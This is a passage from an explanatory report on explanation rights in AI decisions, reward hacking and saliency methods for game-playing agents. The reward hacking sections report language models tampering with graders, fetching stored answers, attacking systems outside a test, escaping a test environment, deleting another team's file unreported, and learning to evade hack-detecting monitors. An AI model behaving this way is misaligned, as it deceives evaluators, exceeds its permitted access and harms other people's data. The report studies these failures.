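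Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

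It is uncertain whether people can use Article 86 yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment kept the general start date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only particular duties and types of system, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. The start date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education is now 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, a company could argue that people cannot invoke it until then.

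### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but for decades lenders there have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A typical reason, such as a short employment history, tells applicants what counted against them but not how much longer they would need to have worked.

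If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can dispute errors with that agency, which then has to investigate. Rodríguez couldn't get anyone to recalculate his score, even though he had a written admission that his form was wrong.

California has adopted similar duties for other decisions. Regulations completed in 2025 cover tools that replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and health care. A business must notify people before it uses such a tool on them. If they ask, it must explain the tool's logic and the outcome in their case. The regulations gave businesses already using these tools until 1 January 2027 to comply.

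Colorado passed a law in 2024 that, in its original form, came closer to what Rodríguez needed. After an unfavourable decision, an organisation would have to give the person the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human reviewer where feasible. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so the terms companies eventually have to follow may differ.

### Proving discrimination without access

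In 2026, judges ruled in two lawsuits that illustrate how hard it is to prove discrimination from outside. The first concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen job applicants. The plaintiffs sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

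In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the plaintiffs' recent additions to the case go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One is a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if proven, so she did not rule on whether the software was biased.

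Workday also says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits such as race, age or disability. Even if that is correct, it doesn't answer the claim about proxies, since an employer could count an unbroken work history as a qualification. To test that claim, the plaintiffs would need data on who applied and whom the software favoured, or a chance to run it on applications that differ only in whether they show an employment gap. Rejected applicants have neither, and many don't know that an employer used such software.

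The workers suing Meta also have to prove that AI was involved. Twenty-six people allege that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, and that it targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July 2026 Judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from completing their dismissals. He observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026). He made no finding in that decision about how Meta had chosen people.

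The workers had also signed agreements to settle disputes by private arbitration, so they can't sue as a group, and whatever one of them uncovers may stay confidential. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that even someone who proved that a system discriminated would have no way to tell other employees. Arbitration makes it hard to collect the most important evidence of discrimination, a pattern visible only across many people's cases.

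### Explanations that protect the decision-maker

Some critics think explanations can make matters worse. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, which summarises a case study of COMPAS in the journal AI & Society, argues that judges have an incentive to follow a risk score whether or not they trust it. A judge who detains a high-risk defendant can point to the science, while one who releases such a defendant has to justify the decision personally and takes the blame if the defendant commits another crime. An explanation such as "prior arrests" then gives the judge a convenient reason to write down, which makes the decision easier to defend without making the score any more certain.

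The incentive is plausible, partly because the public hears about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would not have. However, the case study is conceptual and doesn't measure how often judges defer to COMPAS or whether an explanation makes them defer more. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such assessments about 10% of the time, but that prediction doesn't show how often judges disagree with them.

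Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, reach a similar conclusion from the purposes that reasons serve in law. Officials who expect to give reasons may decide more carefully. Reasons also help people to challenge decisions, show respect for them as people who can reason, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations from machines do only the last of these well. Their point about careful decisions is convincing, since a post-hoc explanation comes too late to change what the model computed.

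An explanation is more useful for challenging a decision if it states what would have changed the result. "High risk because of prior arrests" gives a defendant little to dispute, but "medium risk if you had three fewer arrests" gives a defence lawyer a reason to check whether three of the recorded arrests were somebody else's. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* recommends interpretable models for important decisions, combined with an effective right to contest them, and acknowledges that transparency alone isn't enough. A judge could use a published rule list to avoid responsibility as easily as a secret score, but with the list a defendant could at least recalculate the result and show the judge where it was wrong.

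## How agents exploit a reward function

The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the wrong target, but it only predicted costs. An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts on its surroundings, and a flaw in its reward function can lead to reward hacking, in which training steers the agent towards whatever actions the flaw rewards.

### When a written reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the one the designers wrote, and the one they intended, which would capture everything they care about. Each assigns an expected total reward, J, to every policy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

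J_written(π′) > J_written(π) and J_intended(π′) < J_intended(π)

A written reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the written reward but lowers the intended one. If no two policies fit this description, the written reward is unhackable, and a switch that raises it never lowers the intended reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the written reward (1 to 0) but lower on the intended one (1 to 2). If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may still neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward and lower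 on the intended one.

That second reward is safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it could also clean a room some of the time, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten would have a written reward of 0.9 and an intended reward of 1.9. A policy that always cleans the attic and never the other rooms would score 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second would raise the written reward by 0.1 but lower the intended reward by 0.9.

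Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same total. This is because expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to a policy shift these weights, and if the two reward functions disagree about the relative value of such shifts, some shift will raise one total and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum are considered. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable reward that ranks them differently from the intended one without giving them all the same total, but a neural network that outputs probabilities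 can represent a continuous range of policies.

The theorem concerns what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They also think their definition may be too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they differ only on elaborate behaviour that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the written reward to correlate with the intended one under that policy, as average speed does with short commutes. Hacking occurs if a policy trained on the written reward then does worse than the base policy by the intended standard, for example by leaving commuters worse off than human drivers would.

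### A boat that earns more by not finishing

Agents usually discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives after n steps counts for 0.99ⁿ of its face value. Imagine a boat race in which finishing pays 100 and takes 50 steps. Near the start there is also a group of targets that the boat can hit by going round in a circle, which pays 10 every 5 steps for as long as the boat keeps circling. The two policies are worth:

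- Finishing: 100 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5
- Circling: 10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 10 × 0.99⁵/(1 − 0.99⁵) = 194

The prize must exceed 194/0.605, or about 321, for finishing to be worth more than circling, though the designers may have thought 100 was generous next to 10 for a few targets. A time limit might not help, since circling would still be worth more than finishing (76.6 to 60.5) if the race stopped after 50 steps. A more far-sighted agent would need an even larger prize. With a discount of 0.999, circling is worth 1,994 and the prize would have to be nearly 2,100.

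OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in a benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

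The boat's performance would have looked like a success on a chart of benchmark results. But anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing, and a count of completed laps would have shown the same thing, even to someone who knew nothing about the network that steered it.

Designers often add small intermediate rewards, called shaping rewards, because an agent that earns nothing until it succeeds has little to learn from. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every position a number, its potential, and the agent's reward at each step is 0.99 times the new potential minus the old one. A boat that moves from a potential of 20 to 30 earns 9.7 (0.99 × 30 − 20), but it loses 10.2 going back (0.99 × 20 − 30 = −10.2), so a circuit makes a small loss. Over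 a whole race, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the route, as long as the potential at the finish is zero. They can therefore speed up learning without making the lagoon worth visiting, but they can't correct a final reward that is itself wrong.

### The brick and the hand

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The basic reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else. Random movements would almost never earn this reward, so the researchers designed shaping rewards for the stages in between. But the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. For example, if a program tracks the height of a brick's underside, turning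 the brick upside down raises that point without lifting the brick.

The team also made the task easier without changing the reward function, by starting practice attempts partway through the task, in positions taken from successful runs. The agent then learned to stack in about 1 million steps, compared with up to 10 million when learning from scratch.

The simulated hand that appeared to grasp an object by hovering in front of it was trained on human judgements, not on a reward written by its designers. In the 2017 account by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, which Skalse and colleagues cite, people judged clips of the hand's behaviour, a reward model learned to predict their judgements, and the agent trained on those predictions. The judges saw the scene from one camera, so they rewarded what looked like a grasp from that angle. A better formula would not have helped, because the judges lacked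 information about the distance between the hand and the object, which a second camera might have supplied.

### Physical robots and rewards from AI models

The boat, the arm and the hand existed only in software, but physical robots can exploit rewards too. In a 2004 experiment, a small Lego Mindstorms robot earned reward for staying on a marked path. It could go forward, left or right, and the researchers expected it to follow the path round its bends. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by combining its turns, which let it travel over the straight first stretch again and again. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for moving forward.

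Robot designers increasingly use AI models to score a robot's behavior by comparing camera footage with a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a robot arm on such scores. They instructed the arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and used Robometer, a published reward model, to judge the attempts. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, too little to distinguish from chance.

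The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. The table gives the results of 120 attempts for each kind of policy.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong one instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
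| Trained on repaired Robometer scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-drawer rate almost tripled on a real robot, although the learning took place in simulation. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few attempts. The 14.2-point gap between the Robometer policies and those trained on the true record could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points.

Two checks that engineers rely on would have missed this hack. The first is whether the reward model can tell success from failure. Given one successful and one failed attempt by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the arm achieved almost nothing, which made them easy to score low. When the failure involved a wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The second check is whether the success rate rises during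 training, and it did. Counting laps would have exposed the hack in CoastRunners, but exposing this one required someone to think of counting wrong drawers as well as successes.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting frequency of each outcome by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. For example, a hypothetical policy might start by opening the right drawer 15% of the time, the wrong one 15% of the time and neither the other 70%. If opening either drawer scores β more than opening neither, training multiplies the frequency of both drawer outcomes by 2.72 before rescaling. The right and wrong drawers then each rise to 27%, while attempts that open neither fall to 46%.

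This also explains the repair, which was to score each attempt again on altered images in which every object that the instruction didn't name was back where it had started. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing. In the invented example, it would now score the same as making no progress, and the result would be 32% right and 12% wrong. The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene, which is easier in a simulator than in a workshop.

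The explanation also correctly predicted new results. The second task was to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, the researchers predicted in which of three arrangements Robometer's scores would mislead the training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. The share did not rise in the other two.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models of this kind can also give contradictory scores to the same robot movement when only the wording of the instruction changes.

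### Why more training can make it worse

In the drawer experiments, the intended behaviour and the hack increased together. Skalse and colleagues describe two earlier studies with a different pattern, in which the intended and written rewards both rose at first, then the intended reward dropped suddenly while the written one kept rising. Both can rise at first because nearly every early improvement serves both purposes. In the boat race, for example, the agent has to learn to steer whether it is going to race or circle, and it can't time its turns to meet the reappearing targets until it steers well.

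A weak agent may look safer than it is because it hasn't yet found the flaw in its reward function. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave agents deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. As the agents became more capable, some reached thresholds at which their behaviour changed qualitatively and the intended reward fell sharply. An engineer who tested an agent just before such a threshold would have seen no reason to stop training.

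Not every improvement in training is dangerous. If the written reward favours the intended behaviour, a stronger agent will get closer to that behaviour, as the policies that Luo and colleagues trained on the true record of success did. Designers seldom know whether their reward favours the intended behaviour, so Skalse and colleagues advise them to use a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate the policy separately before anyone relies on it.

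### Software agents that cheat on tests

Language models that write and run code now do many tasks that a program can score, and they have learned to exploit the scoring. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models including OpenAI's o3 did this on programming and research tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents. One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. The scoring program compared the result with a correct answer it had already calculated. The code o3 wrote searched the running program for that answer, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the work properly, so the scoring program recorded a correct result in almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the function that marked its work with one that always awarded full marks.

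METR wasn't training the model, so nothing in these tests was strictly a reward. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what earned reward in training, where the tasks were presumably similar. That inference is reasonable, but outsiders haven't seen the training.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two collections of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the other collection, RE-Bench, and on one of its tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this was because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, but those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the cause is uncertain. The rates may also be too low. METR found suspicious runs by looking for improbably high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it compared the two methods on an older model, each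 missed cases that the other caught.

Unlike the boat's network, which had no information about what a race is for, o3 could state what its users wanted. METR asked it ten times whether a hack it had proposed adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. In one task it planned a hack in most runs whatever the instruction, including 14 of 20 runs in which the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that mattered in the real world. METR concedes that this story was contrived and that the model could probably tell. People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

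Newer models still do this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on tests in which models had to find hidden strings of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. The institute set rules for the hacking and counted any action outside them as cheating. All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task.

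One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were running without their usual safeguards for a test escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to retrieve the answer to a benchmark problem.

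Such cheating also undermines the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent completes a task using information it would not have in the situation the task is meant to imitate. An agent that looks up the published fix for a software bug gets the same score as one that works out the fix, so the score is a poor measure of how either would handle a new bug.

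### How common it is now

The widest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. In December 2026 the rates included:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
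| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes the method. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

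A cheating rate of 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios, might mean that a model cheats rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the others. The second kind of model would be easier to guard against if its users knew which scenario it was. These figures are also not directly comparable with METR's or AISI's, because each group used different tasks and defined cheating differently.

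The seven models with the lowest rates of reward hacking all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, so greater ability alone doesn't explain the cheating. AISI likewise found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The large differences among Google's own models fit that conclusion. These findings don't contradict the experiments on simpler agents, in which the reward stayed the same and only the agent's ability changed. Developers of language models can change both the reward and the model's ability, and they have commercial reasons to remove behavior that annoys customers.

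Cawley (2026) gives the reason to worry about trivial cases of cheating in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan's averages can't show whether a model that cheats over disk space would also cheat when much more depended on it. METR's prompt about real research gives some support to the idea that it would, though the stakes there were fictional.

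### From one agent to another

Companies often run many agents together, and cheating can spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with a total of 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

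Agents can learn a cheat from a teammate's submission even if it was rejected. Vaid changed only the label on the submission and found that most agents copied a cheat even when the label said "rejected". When the record stated that an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated.

The effect carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These experiments changed what the agents read, so they show how far exposure can spread a habit within a group. They do not test whether a model that learns to hack during training becomes less trustworthy in other ways. METR argues that it might, because training that rewards hacks favours models that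 ignore their developers' wishes over models that respect them, but does not present this as a finding.

### Repairing the reward or punishing the agent

When developers catch an agent cheating, METR prefers that they remove the opportunity rather than penalise the behaviour. If they subtract reward for each hack that a monitoring model detects, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking in ways the monitor can't recognise. METR cites experiments in which heavy training of this sort produced agents that evaded the monitor. It recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then correcting them, so that the hacks no longer earn reward. It also says developers should look harder if blatant hacks stop appearing, because the remaining ones may only have become less obvious.

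Repairing a specific flaw can be very effective. In the drawer experiment, the altered images removed almost all of the extra errors on the physical arm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more general guarantee for a method that uses feedback to correct a reward function. It proves that the best policy under the corrected reward does at least as well, by the intended standard, as a chosen reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but it sets only a minimum. If the reference policy opens the right drawer one time in ten, a policy that does the same satisfies the guarantee.

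After the boat race, OpenAI mostly suggested ways to avoid writing the reward by hand: copying human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. OpenAI pointed out that inferring the reward from other games could also go wrong. An agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where it matters. Human ratings aren't safe either, as the hovering hand trained on them shows.

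Telling the agent about the problem is the simplest remedy, but it had little effect on o3. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides a way to test it on newer models. The benchmark plants known loopholes in ordinary programming tasks, so a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or another model judging the transcript. Researchers can compare prompts that describe the loophole with prompts that don't mention it, and test whether a general instruction to be honest also stops agents from using loopholes its author didn't anticipate.

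Planted loopholes are easy to count, but a developer has to notice any other hack before fixing it. Watching the boat was enough to reveal its hack, as was reading o3's code, which usually made the hack explicit. Other hacks are harder to see from outside. To find them, researchers may have to examine what a policy responds to, as they have with agents that play Pinball and Pong, or search a language model's stated reasoning for signs of a plan to cheat.

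## What explanation methods reveal about game-playing agents and robots

Observers can spot an agent's fault by watching it when it visibly does the wrong thing, as OpenAI's boat did. If the agent does the right thing for a reason that would fail elsewhere, the fault stays hidden until circumstances change. Researchers have studied both problems mainly with agents that play old Atari video games, which need little computing power and are easy to alter.

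### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who traced the horse classifier's success to a source tag, used the same kind of heatmap on a neural network that played Atari Pinball better than people do. After the network had trained for a long time, the heatmap highlighted a few pixels around high-scoring switches and almost nothing on the flippers, which human players need to keep the ball in play.

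The researchers then looked at the games that had produced these heatmaps. The agent moved the ball towards a switch without using the flippers and ran it over the switch four times, which activated a score multiplier. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch, scoring indefinitely. A real pinball machine tilts after a few hard shoves, and the player loses the ball. The Atari game has a tilt mechanism too, but the agent's nudges never triggered it. The strategy was a sensible way to maximize the game's score, so it counts as reward hacking only if the designers wanted an agent that could play something like real pinball.

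The nudging was visible on the screen, and counting flipper movements would have exposed it without the heatmaps. But the agent scored well, so nobody had a reason to look for the problem until the heatmaps pointed to it.

### What mattered to a Pong agent

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that affect a decision. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again and compared its raw scores for the possible actions. If π is the list of scores for the original frame and π′ the list for the blurred one, the saliency of the patch is

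S = ½ ‖π − π′‖²

The saliency of a patch of the screen is half the sum of the squared differences between the network's scores before and after blurring that patch. Suppose a network scores "up" at 2.0, "down" at 0.5 and "stay" at 0.1, and blurring the ball changes these to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1. The saliency of that patch is ½ × (1² + 1² + 0²) = 1. Repeating this every five pixels gives a map of the whole screen.

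Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that played Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. It won over 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But saliency maps suggested that as the ball approached, the agent's decisions depended on little except its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. It had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this opponent and might not work against another.

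The maps are also consistent with another explanation. The network had a memory of earlier frames, and the researchers blurred only the current one. If the agent had already predicted the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball at the last moment would change little, even though the ball had determined the shot. The researchers separately found that memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this explanation. A different opponent or a less predictable ball would have helped settle the question, but they did not test either.

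The researchers got firmer evidence from an experiment in which they knew which agents could use a shortcut. At the top of the screen, they added "hint pixels" that encoded the move a strong player would make, and they trained agents to copy that player. Control agents saw random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them. In the saliency maps, however, the hint pixels were bright only for the agents that could use them.

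The maps also helped non-experts. After 31 students watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, 15 thought the agent that relied on hints had the more robust strategy, and 11 chose the control agent. When they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 8 chose the agent with hints and 18 chose the control. The improvement is encouraging, but 13 students still didn't give the right answer. The hint pixels were also an easy case, like the source tag, because they were separate from everything in the game.

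Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to investigate failures. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents tracked the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts they were supposed to avoid, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty.

### When researchers change the game

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Lapuschkin et al. and Greydanus et al. had both seen heatmaps brighten around the tunnel and took this as a sign of strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such interpretations with a version of the game that let them move objects directly, so the altered screens were ones the game could produce.

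If an agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways with its tunnel intact. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right, so its saliency depended heavily on location. This weakens the claim that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel. They measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the result doesn't show whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel. They had also trained their own agent, so the result doesn't establish what the earlier agents had learned.

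Atrey and colleagues ran two more tests on Amidar, a maze game with enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent might use the score to keep its place in a memorised route. When they altered the displayed score, the agent earned less, usually because it died sooner, and the size of the drop depended on the type of alteration. The display did affect play, as the maps suggested. But its saliency followed much the same pattern however they altered it, so the maps gave almost no indication of how each alteration affected play.

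The other test checked the researchers' impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, and moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues found 11 papers that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence. Some couldn't have been tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it.

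### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map can also fail to show what a network has learned, regardless of how people interpret it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers and drawing the map again. Everything the network has learned is in its parameters, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned. The paper uses a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, to illustrate how an explanation should depend on the parameters. The model's gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

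According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the popular methods that failed the randomisation test included Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which both alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. Their maps might look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unaltered do respond to the randomisation.

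*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be due as much to the photographs as to the method. Passing doesn't prove much either. Greydanus and colleagues made their maps by running the network itself, so new parameters would almost certainly change the maps, but someone could still misinterpret them.

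People should therefore treat an explanation of an agent as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should result. A researcher can then change the object and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The change should affect as little else as possible. For instance, moving the player's figure across the maze alters its distance from every enemy, so a change in behaviour could have several causes.

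### An agent that followed its opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people could read, and then tested what they read. Their agents work in three stages:

- A program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
- Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
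- A decision tree chooses an action from these quantities.

The researchers trained a small neural network to choose the actions, then fitted the tree to imitate it. The tree itself plays the game, so it is more than a surrogate used for explanation. On nine Atari games, the agents performed about as well as ordinary deep networks or better.

Unexpectedly, the tree for Pong chose moves by comparing the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then examined the opponent and found that its paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the ball's height and the opponent's paddle height was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

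To test this, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while leaving the opponent in play. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for their own agents and for ordinary deep networks trained on the normal game, although an agent that tracked the ball should have coped. Saliency maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong. Rudin's objection to heatmaps applies here, since the maps couldn't show how the networks combined the three objects or that they depended so heavily on the opponent's paddle.

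Hiding a paddle also produces a screen that the networks never saw in training, and a deep network may fail on an unfamiliar screen for other reasons. A second altered game is therefore useful. In it, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer follows the ball's even though nothing has been removed from the screen. Delfosse and colleagues cite the results of both games as evidence that the saliency maps were misleading.

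Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent, which then played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. An ordinary deep network has no such list to edit. But the method depends on having a good list, and they read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When they simulated a less reliable detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents that used a neural network in place of the tree still learned well on every game except Kangaroo. People also have to choose the relations in advance, and distances between objects don't capture, for example, the layout of a maze.

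### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

The Pong agent was correctly rewarded for winning points, but it learned a rule that matched good play only while the opponent behaved as usual. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies a related failure, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

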